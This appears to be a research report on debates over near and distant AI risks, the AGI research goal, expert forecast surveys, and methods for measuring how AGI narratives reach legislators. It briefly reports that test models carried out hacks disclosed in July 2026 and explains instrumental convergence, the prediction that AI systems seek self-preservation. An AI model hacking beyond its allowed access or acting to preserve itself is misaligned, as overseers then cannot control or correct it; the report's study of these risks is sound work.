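Price asks why we shouldn't care about both near and distant risks and the connections between them. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that concern about one danger usually adds to concern about others. It accepts that people sometimes use one worry to dismiss another, and says that critics of existential risk often do so. But it treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false, which is too strong for a study of how individuals rate risks. Gilardi concluded more modestly in a University of Zurich statement that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

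Some legal tools work for both kinds of harm. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections can reveal a model that helps build weapons or one that gives teenagers dangerous advice. In July 2026 California was considering a bill that would make companies assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them, much as frontier laws require for the largest models. But a law that covers only the largest models will miss a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. The EU AI Act's gap around companion chatbots is similar.

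Ignoring a real danger can also do harm. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing closes it even if there are also potholes to repair. But people can imagine many disasters with tiny, unmeasurable probabilities, and no legislature can act on all of them. Loss of control over AI has not been in that category since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacks by test models in July 2026. Price's principle gives a committee a reason to keep the subject on its agenda, but not a way to decide how many hours to take from a hearing on hiring software.

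## How the goal of AGI affects researchers and their funding

Researchers, like legislators, have to choose how to spend their time, and few can work for long without funding. In July 2025, sixteen researchers argued at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, that AGI had become a bad guide for these choices. Their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), describes six "traps" that lead the field to adopt poor goals. It argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse, but not that such talk created them.

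### The six traps

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and assume that they share a goal. Researchers, companies and journalists often do this with AGI, even though they define it differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that using a familiar word hides this disagreement. They treat open argument about contested ideas, such as AGI, privacy and fairness, as healthy.

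Vague goals also lead to what they call "supercharging bad science". A team that never says what would count as failure can present almost any result as a step towards AGI. One 2022 paper treated a model's ability to connect objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether this resembled what people do when they imagine something. Researchers also explore their data until they find a pattern and then report it as if they had set out to test it, which is harder to notice when the goal is as vague as AGI.

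"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about values as purely technical. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment it might face, V is the total reward it can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An agent scores highly if it earns a lot of reward in many environments, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. The formula counts only reward and gives simpler environments more weight, so it is not neutral. Someone who thinks intelligence includes tact, or good judgement about a particular community, would need a different measure.

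In a "goal lottery", luck or money leads researchers to adopt a goal that lacks merit. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, partly because the field's gatekeepers preferred other approaches. Neural networks returned in the 2010s, partly because chips that happened to suit them had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a similar problem in the pursuit of top scores on popular tests, because high scores bring publicity and money even when they reveal little about how a model performs in ordinary use.

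"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. Developers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its performance on data it has never seen. A vague promise of generality also makes testing difficult because a system that is supposed to work in any environment, unlike a lift, has no normal operating conditions to test it under.

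The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is that people outside a small part of computer science have little say in the field's goals. One example is photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, which the press reported in 2015. In the paper's view, the goal of AGI adds to the problem when developers say that a model can replace experts in a profession and journalists repeat the claim without asking those experts. The goal also favours research that needs enormous computing power, and even top universities have only a fraction of what the large companies have.

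These are real problems, but the paper gives little evidence that talk of AGI has made them worse. The failure of the photo software had nothing to do with AGI, and researchers were trying to raise test scores long before most of them used the term. Establishing the link would require comparing research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. The argument is most convincing on computing power, since companies that pursue AGI have spent far more on data centres than any university could.

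### Recommendations and a reply

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals specifically enough for others to check whether they have met them. They also recommend that the field pursue many goals by many methods, and share computing power more evenly among them. They want other disciplines, users, data labellers and people affected by the results to help choose the goals. If researchers still want a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as open to dispute as AGI and fits badly with their call for specific goals, though they hope that democratic procedures could settle what it means.

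Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether a better definition of AGI would be enough, such as the levels of AGI that Google DeepMind researchers modelled on the levels of automation in cars. They concede that such work avoids some of the traps, but argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field. They also argue that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

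A more serious reply is that belief in AGI led some laboratories to attempt what most researchers thought impossible. The scientific society AAAI (2025) recalls in a report on the future of AI that researchers had learned from past disappointments not to speculate. It adds that even five years earlier, most of them would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with plain English instructions about how a wise and peaceful person would respond. OpenAI spent heavily on ever larger models that predicted the next word, hoping that general ability would follow. General models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a machine-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A funder who insisted on specific goals in 2018 might have paid for separate programs to translate, summarise and prove theorems,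 and never discovered that one model could learn to do all three.

But specific goals also contributed. Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. AlphaFold, which won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize, was built only to predict the shapes of proteins, although it came from a laboratory that Legg and others founded to build AGI.

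The reply also supports only the claim that it was good for some laboratories to pursue AGI while most of the field did something else, which is close to the variety that the position paper recommends. AGI was an unpopular goal in 2018 but now attracts most of the money, so the next unpopular idea may have more trouble finding support than AGI did then.

### What researchers have expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a smaller survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of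 an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents thought most of 39 specific tasks would probably be feasible within ten years, but they expected a few to take much longer, including proving publishable theorems and solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, less than three years later.

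A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on a report for AAAI between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and surveyed 475 others, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). About two-thirds of the 475 worked at universities. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, though they could still have expected AGI soon from some new technique. Companies have since built bigger models and also changed their training methods. They and their critics disagree about whether the result is AGI, so nobody can yet say whether the 76% were right.

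More than 60% of the survey's respondents thought that human-like reasoning would need a system at least half "symbolic", meaning that it works with explicit rules and not just learned patterns. This answer now looks less accurate, because language models do advanced mathematics with a far smaller share of hand-built rules, though some rely on a symbolic program to check their proofs.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents to the same survey gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. The choice was artificial, since someone could easily want both, but the answers still suggest that most academic researchers had not made AGI their guiding goal. The position paper addresses "the AI research community", but its advice matters most for a few companies. In the survey, 70% also opposed pausing research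 until safety mechanisms were ready, though 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company developed.

The newest forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts in industry, universities and policy, set up to collect precise predictions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In April and May 2026, the panel made forecasts about AGI, defined by the organisers as a commercial system that outperforms about nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost of their labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. The institute's heading gives the forecast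 as AGI "by 2050", but these figures imply only a 40% chance by then (half of 80%), and the chance would reach 50% some years later.

The panel may be too cautious. It also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert takes. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Software is easier for AI than many other desk jobs because a program can often check the answer, so a forecast that is too low for software may be reasonable for law or management.

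### The effect of wording and selection

Grace and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question matters. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The first group's answer was 2047 and the second's was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The researchers could not explain the gap. The second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made the difficulties easier to imagine.

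They also asked the question in two ways, giving half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asking for years, and giving the other half fixed years and asking for probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. A journalist could therefore have accurately quoted 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey.

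Who answers matters about as much, because people who forecast AI in their spare time are likely to think that it is moving fast. By February 2026, nearly 2,000 people had predicted when AGI would arrive on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that volunteers in a contest to predict AI's progress in 2025 were even more confident.

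| Respondents | Source | What has to happen | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in a forecasting exercise | AI Futures Project | AI is better than people at every mental task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | 80,000 Hours | AI meets four set conditions | 2033 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
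| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The expert panel's question is unusual because it concerns agreement that AGI has arrived. A member who thinks it already has could still forecast 2040 if they expect colleagues to take that long to accept it. Many of the experts don't do AI research. Of the 277 who answered a survey in August and September 2025, 63 were computer scientists, and the others were economists, policy think tank staff and people from industry, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

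Even a survey of published researchers leaves people out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics specialist who later co-wrote the position paper against AGI. She pointed out that Grace and colleagues had not included the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation, and she suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

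Estimates of danger also depend on the pace of progress that the question assumes. In May and June 2026, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If a survey didn't specify the pace, its answers would partly reflect how fast each respondent expected AI to advance.

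Researchers may also worry about other things when nobody suggests a catastrophe to them. In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers (*Visions, values, voices*, 2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) examined whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate represented the field. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But an open question shows what comes to people's minds first, which isn't the same as what they believe. Someone who writes about misinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked for a number.

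### Familiarity with AI safety

If expectations spread through reading and conversation, researchers who know the arguments for catastrophic risk should be more worried about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested this by asking 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, which help with almost any goal.

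Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well. Field's abstract overstates the gap in knowledge by saying that only 21% had *heard* of it. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that talk of catastrophic risk was overstated, or that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, though (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. In such a sample, a handful of people who are both worried and well read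 can produce much of a correlation this small.

Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause. He randomly assigned participants one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and afterwards. Three of the readings warned of dangers from advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects. We would expect this if worried people seek out the arguments more often than the arguments make people worried. But only 87 participants got past the reading, and a few minutes with an excerpt is a weak test of the effect of spending years among colleagues who take the subject seriously.

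### Promises in grant applications

Surveys measure what researchers believe, but researchers can change how they describe their work without changing the work itself or their beliefs about AGI.

Between 2017 and 2019, Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists, identified by pseudonyms, about the hype around AI in general, not just AGI. "Douglas Medicliff", who works on computing inspired by biology, said that a proposal has to "fire the imagination of the people reading it". "Shengin Eering" said that researchers coin terms to make their work sound more exciting, but that underneath the various names "they're just algorithms". "Paolo Oceanio-Marinetti", who studies the movement of water and did not consider himself an AI specialist, found it easier to get money for untested ideas after machine learning became fashionable.

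AAAI notes that before neural networks took off, even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical side of their work. A count of how often "AI" or "AGI" appears in grant applications would therefore reflect which labels are fashionable as well as any change in the research itself.

One interviewee, "Lloyd Fluidic", told Galanos how AI had become a priority for British funders. A senior colleague of his had sat next to the science minister, David Willetts, on a train to London while Willetts was writing a paper on seven "great technologies" that Britain should invest in. The colleague persuaded him to add robotics and AI as an eighth. Fluidic regarded this as a turning point for public research funding. The story is second-hand, and Galanos does not know how far the meeting was accidental, but it fits Fluidic's wider complaint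 that senior researchers advise the funding councils on what to support, help to word the call for proposals, and then apply for the money themselves.

Another interviewee, "Aaron Auticous", defended the big promises. He thought that AI pioneers who announced what machines would soon do were making "motivational statements" to inspire themselves and others, and that politicians mistook these for predictions. His distinction may describe some AGI forecasts well, but it is little help to an official deciding whether to believe one, because motivational statements and predictions use the same words.

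### Changes in what researchers study

According to Fluidic, funding can change how researchers describe their work without changing the work itself. His group tells funders what they want to hear. He said that researchers who do this "actually use the money to do something else" once the grant arrives, and that nobody checked afterwards. Medicliff did the research that interested him most without a grant, in his spare time or through his doctoral students.

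Others thought that funders did affect what people studied. "Otto Sensious", who works on computer vision, said that it had become harder to take on doctoral students who were completely free to choose their topic. "Wolfgang Swarmroboter" complained that project funding rewards promises and "just produces better promises", and he preferred to fund institutions that had already done good research. All 25 interviewees were in one country and spoke before ChatGPT existed, and researchers may enjoy presenting themselves as too independent to follow fashion. The pressure on doctoral students is more worrying, because a student who trains in a fashionable subject may stay in it for a whole career.

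Expectations may also affect hiring. "Marta Objectividez", who had recently moved from a large technology company to a university, imagined employers seeing their rivals hire so many people and deciding to open an AI laboratory "just in case". But she could not tell whether hype or real progress had caused the growth, and thought it might be both.

In AAAI's more recent survey, 74% of those who answered a set of questions about hype agreed that it drives the directions of AI research. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter with this result, adds that only 36% of respondents chose to answer those questions, which means that about 127 of about 170 people agreed. People annoyed by hype were probably more likely to answer. The question's wording, which included "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", also assumes that the gap between AI's image and its real abilities hinders research.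 Even so, agreement from about 127 researchers is more than anecdotal evidence that hype affects their field. The survey didn't cover whether hype dictates their own choice of topic, though few would say that it does.

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) explains how such an effect could arise. Private investors put about 18 times as much into AI in 2022 as in 2013, and they expect quick returns. Researchers who depend on this money have reason to exaggerate how new their work is and play down its problems. Doing so attracts more money to the same subjects. Thais argues that this happens but does not measure it. She also treats the expectation of near-term AGI as the most widespread unscientific belief about AI, a judgement that was easier to defend in 2024 than after the results of 2026. If general models are advancing quickly, researchers who switch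 to them may be responding to evidence of progress rather than to hype.

### The growth of AI safety research

AI safety research is the clearest case of an expectation of AGI changing what people study, and its funders often gave that expectation as their reason. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start a centre under Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, as part of a programme on the risks of advanced AI. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and said that superintelligence could arrive within ten years.

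These grants may not have changed anyone's mind. Russell had already warned about the danger in a 2014 newspaper article, two years before the Berkeley grant. The money let him hire students and colleagues who might otherwise have worked on something else. Funders can also withdraw, as when OpenAI broke up the team behind its grant programme five months after announcing the programme.

According to AAAI's report, research on AI ethics and safety developed partly outside computer science. Most academic researchers avoided speculation, so philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the discussion of machines that surpass people. Work on present harms found somewhat more support at universities and developed its own conferences. Researchers on the two topics have since moved closer together, and about 700 people attended the first conference of an association for "safe and ethical" AI in February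 2025. In AAAI's survey, 58% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics, even though safety funding had grown.

Some safety research would exist even if nobody expected AGI, because companies need their chatbots to follow instructions and avoid insulting customers. But concern about far more capable systems led to some of the methods companies now use for this. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on long-term safety, showed that people could train an AI system by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Some safety researchers regret this because the method made models more useful, attracted investment and may have brought forward the systems they were worried about.

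## How independent researchers could measure the influence

Nobody seems to have followed an AGI narrative from the people who tell it to a government's decision. Most studies cover a single step, and their countries, years and definitions differ too much for the results to be combined. A few universities could do better by choosing one narrative, such as the forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030, and following it among the same legislators and officials for several years. Much of the material they would need is already public.

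| Step | Data | Unit counted | Comparison | Result that would count against influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Meeting registers, lobbying returns, staff careers | One official's contact with one organisation | Officials who later acted on AGI, and colleagues in similar posts who did not | Both groups had the same amount of contact |
| Attention | Committee agendas and witness lists | One hearing | Committees that heard the narrative, and similar ones that did not | AGI reaches both sets of agendas equally often |
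| Belief | Repeated confidential surveys | One person's change of forecast | People who heard the narrative, and similar people who did not | Both groups change their forecasts by the same amount |
| Public speech | Coded debates | One speech | Each speaker before and after contact, and similar speakers without contact | The speaker already told the story, or both groups take it up equally |
| Decision | Dated drafts of bills, budgets and funding calls | One changed clause or budget line | Drafts from before and after contact, and similar texts whose authors had no contact | The provision was in the earlier draft, or appears equally often in both sets of texts |

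### Exposure: meetings, lobbying and careers

The EU keeps unusually good records of lobbying meetings. European commissioners, their advisers and the Commission's managers may meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and must publish each meeting and its minutes within two weeks, according to Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel's *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (2025). But the rules exempt chance encounters, most contacts with foreign governments, and replies to an official's specific request for facts or expertise. If the Commission asks an AI company's scientist when she expects AGI, her answer may not appear in the register.

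A change in disclosure rules can also look like a change in lobbying. In *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025), the campaign group Transparency International EU counted 5,813 meetings in the first four months or so of the Commission that took office in December 2024, up from 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission. But by then about 1,100 more officials had to publish their meetings. A researcher comparing the two periods should count only meetings held by officials in posts that both sets of rules cover. Kergueno also counts a meeting once for each organisation present, which suits a study of access but overstates how many meetings took place.

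American lobbying returns are less precise, because lobbyists name the bodies they contacted but not the individual lawmakers. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Researchers can't tell from these returns whether anyone discussed AGI, so they would have to combine them with position papers, written testimony or interviews.

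Measured growth in lobbying also depends on whether researchers count lobbyists or pairings of a lobbyist with a client. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched US lobbying returns for AI, data centres and driverless vehicles on behalf of Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants AI regulated. The number of people lobbying on these subjects rose by 168% between 2022 and 2025, to 3,570. The number of pairings rose by 265%, because many lobbyists took on more clients. They found more than 1,000 clients in 2025, whereas the research group OpenSecrets found 774, according to Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying, AI is now a major*. The wider search terms probably explain part of the gap. Public Citizen blames this lobbying for the lack of federal regulation, but its figures show only that lobbying grew while Congress passed little.

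Expectations about AGI can enter government through hiring, without any meeting. Researchers could treat each official's year in a post as one observation and compare offices that hired someone from an AI company or safety group with similar offices that did not. If an office's staff discussed AGI just as much before the hire, the new employee did not bring the idea.

Public filings make some of these careers easy to reconstruct. In The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), four campaign groups used them to argue that the EU's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, had a conflict of interest. He chairs the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens and, they wrote, owned more than $4 million of shares in the AI company C3.ai. These facts show a financial interest, but a researcher would need other evidence of what he told the Commission about the future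 of AI.

### Attention and public speech: hearings and debates

Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) is a good example of how to study debates. It examines how 33 national parliaments discussed AI and work between January 2023 and April 2026. The researchers collected about 1.5 million speeches and searched them for a deliberately broad list of AI terms in many languages, which left 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. They gave the model the speech and the coding instructions but not the speaker's party, which reduces the risk of coding by stereotype, although a speech often reveals the party.

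Speeches that mentioned AI made up 1.06% of the total in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026. Speeches about AGI will be much rarer, so to avoid missing them, the search needs to include phrases such as "smarter than humans" and "loss of control" as well as the term itself. This wider search will also return irrelevant speeches, but researchers can discard those later.

Chueri and Törnberg coded what speakers thought AI would do to workers separately from what they wanted governments to do about it. A codebook, the written rules that coders follow, should separate predictions from policy preferences for AGI too. Coders should first record whether the speaker expects AGI, and then when they expect it, who they think will build it, what consequences they predict and what policy they want. Without the first step, coders could mistake a speech about beating China in AI for evidence that the speaker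 expects AGI.

An AGI codebook could start with the three camps that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared (existential risk, accelerationism and critical scholarship). *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes an earlier scheme with four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Neither scheme has a separate category for the race with China, so the codebook would have to add one.

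The wording of the prompt also matters. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model whether a sentence from a parliamentary speech on AI contains a frame. Almost any political sentence stresses one side of an issue, which could count as a frame, so a model could reasonably answer yes nearly every time. A better question is whether the speaker says that AI will match or exceed people at most mental work. It would also be better to give the model the whole speech, since a speaker may make this forecast in one sentence and a related demand several sentences later.

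Researchers can code small sets of hearings by hand. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It first lists who was and was not invited, then groups short passages by theme. Measuring influence would also require hearings by similar committees that did not invite people who talk about AGI.

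*Bottom Up?*, a study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that US state legislators consistently followed Congress in the issues they discussed, and also responded to the public in their own states. A campaign that briefed state legislators in September 2026 could easily take credit for attention that Congress had prompted. Researchers could reduce this error by comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators in the same state and week.

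### Checking language models against people

No team could read 1.5 million speeches, so a model has to do most of the coding. Simple percentages are a poor check on its work. If 1% of speeches mention AGI, a model that never finds any will be right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

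A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used this measure to compare 13 language models with people on tasks from 14 political science studies. Each author independently coded 100 texts per study. On the seven tasks where they agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On one task, judging whether a speech was emotive, their own alpha was −0.02, so there was no reliable human standard for judging the models.

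When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one task, their agreement with each other rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. None of the three researchers had trained for the tasks, however, so a practised team of coders might set a higher standard for the models.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested whether a study that relies on a model's labels reaches the right conclusion. They used 18 models on 37 tasks and checked 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. By choosing among models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but researchers can still try several prompts and report only the result they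 like.

These two findings are compatible, because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still bias a study if its mistakes favour one side. Suppose it often misses references to AGI in speeches by Republicans but seldom in speeches by Democrats. Its overall score could still be good, even though every comparison between the parties was wrong. Researchers should therefore report the error rate separately for each party, language and comparison group.

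For a study of AGI, a sensible procedure would be as follows.

1. Two people who disagree about AGI independently code a few hundred speeches, some chosen at random and some because they probably mention AGI. They revise the rules wherever they differ.
2. At least three models from different developers code a new set. People review the speeches on which the models disagree, because Nakamura and colleagues found that these also tend to divide human readers.
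3. The team fixes the rules, models and prompts, and tests them on a random set of speeches that nobody has used before.
4. The team codes everything and reports a range for cases that remain unclear. If 80 of 1,000 speeches clearly forecast AGI and 30 more might, the honest answer is between 8% and 11%.

At least one of the models should have freely downloadable weights, so that others can repeat the work after a company withdraws its product. This also avoids relying entirely on models made by the companies being studied. If a study used only Claude to judge Anthropic's influence on Congress, some readers would doubt the results even if Claude classified every text correctly.

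### Belief: the same people, asked again

To survey belief, researchers should draw a random sample from a complete list of legislators, senior staff and officials. Every six months, they should ask the same people for the years by which they think AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, using the same definition of AGI each time. Surveying the same people makes changes much easier to detect. If their answers in two rounds have a correlation of 0.7, researchers can estimate the average change as precisely as they could by drawing new samples more than three times as large for each round.

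The main difficulty is getting legislators and their staff to answer. Only about 2% of US state legislators completed the 2021 survey on AI policy. At that rate, getting 111 answers would take about 5,550 invitations, and those who replied would probably be unusually interested in AI. Researchers could pay staff for their time, offer short interviews, and compare people who reply early with those who need several reminders. Scoring public statements, as the LessWrong post on Congress did, costs much less but can't replace confidential answers.

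The survey could also ask respondents to name the last AGI forecast they had read or heard, and to predict something unrelated, such as when commercial fusion power will arrive. If their dates for fusion moved earlier by as much as their dates for AGI, they might have become more optimistic about technology in general. The team could invite a few respondents each day so that, if there were a sudden warning like the one in September 2026, they could compare otherwise similar groups who answered before and after it.

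### Decisions: what changed between drafts

To measure influence on decisions, researchers should collect every dated version of a bill, budget or call for research proposals and record each change separately. They can then search letters and reports from companies and campaigners for the same wording. A match suggests a link if the outside text came first, but both authors may have copied an older source. Researchers should also record the proposed changes that officials rejected, because counting only the accepted ones would make a lobbyist who got one clause out of forty look very successful.

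Researchers have begun collecting some of this data. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) describes two Rutgers University researchers' plans to track every state AI bill and the evidence behind it, and to follow bills sponsored by legislators with scientific training. Recording which bills cite forecasts of AGI would add little work.

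Funders often state their expectations openly in calls for proposals. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* starts from the view that advances in AI over the next five years could give enormous power to whoever controls the systems. Researchers could test whether such calls change what scientists study by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, so if both move equally towards the funder's subject, the money did not cause the move. Researchers should examine each applicant's methods and results, not just the labels in titles and abstracts.

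### A worked example

Suppose a research institute briefs ten parliamentary committees on a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030. Ten similar committees get no briefing. Each committee holds 30 hearings in the six months before the briefing and 30 in the six months after. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Committees | Hearings where a member raised AGI, before | After | Change |
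|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed | 4% (12 of 300) | 13% (39 of 300) | +9 points |
| Not briefed | 3% (9 of 300) | 7% (21 of 300) | +4 points |

Comparing the briefed committees only with their own past would overstate the briefing's effect, because AGI also came up more often in the other committees, presumably due to the news. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the other committees' four-point rise from the briefed committees' nine-point rise, leaving an estimated effect of five points.

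The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the briefing. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends in several years of earlier hearings. If mentions of AGI were already rising faster in the briefed committees, perhaps because their chairs asked for the briefing, the five points partly reflect the committees' existing interest.

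The five-point gap could also be due to chance, because a single enthusiastic chair might account for most of it. The researcher can divide the same 20 committees into two groups of ten in all 184,756 possible ways and calculate the gap each time. If more than 5% of these divisions give a gap of at least five points in either direction, the result is weak evidence.

Suppose a company releases an impressive new model in the week of the briefing. The subtraction removes the release's effect only if the release affected both groups equally. But the institute probably briefed the science and defence committees, whose members follow AI closely, while the other committees deal with subjects such as housing. Suppose ordinary news adds three points everywhere, and the release adds six points in the briefed committees and one in the others. The changes are again nine and four, so the estimate is still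 five points, although the briefing had no effect.

A lottery could solve this problem, though more hearings would not. The institute could pair similar committees, making ten pairs, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which committee gets the briefing in March and which in October. A release in March would then affect both groups about equally, and every committee would have had the briefing by the end of the year. However, if the release made members more receptive to the briefing, the estimate would apply only to weeks with a similar release.

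Researchers cannot randomly assign the timing of an event like Jacob Coxon's resignation, which came five days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. They could instead collect many warnings over several years and compare those made near the time of a major release with the rest. They should list the releases and incidents before examining how politicians responded, or they will be tempted to remember them selectively.

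### How many offices a study needs

For an experiment that compares two shares, such as the percentage of offices in each group that open a message, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two shares. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference between p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> if it is real. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% requires 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 offices per group. The roughly 7,300 US state legislative offices are enough for four such groups.

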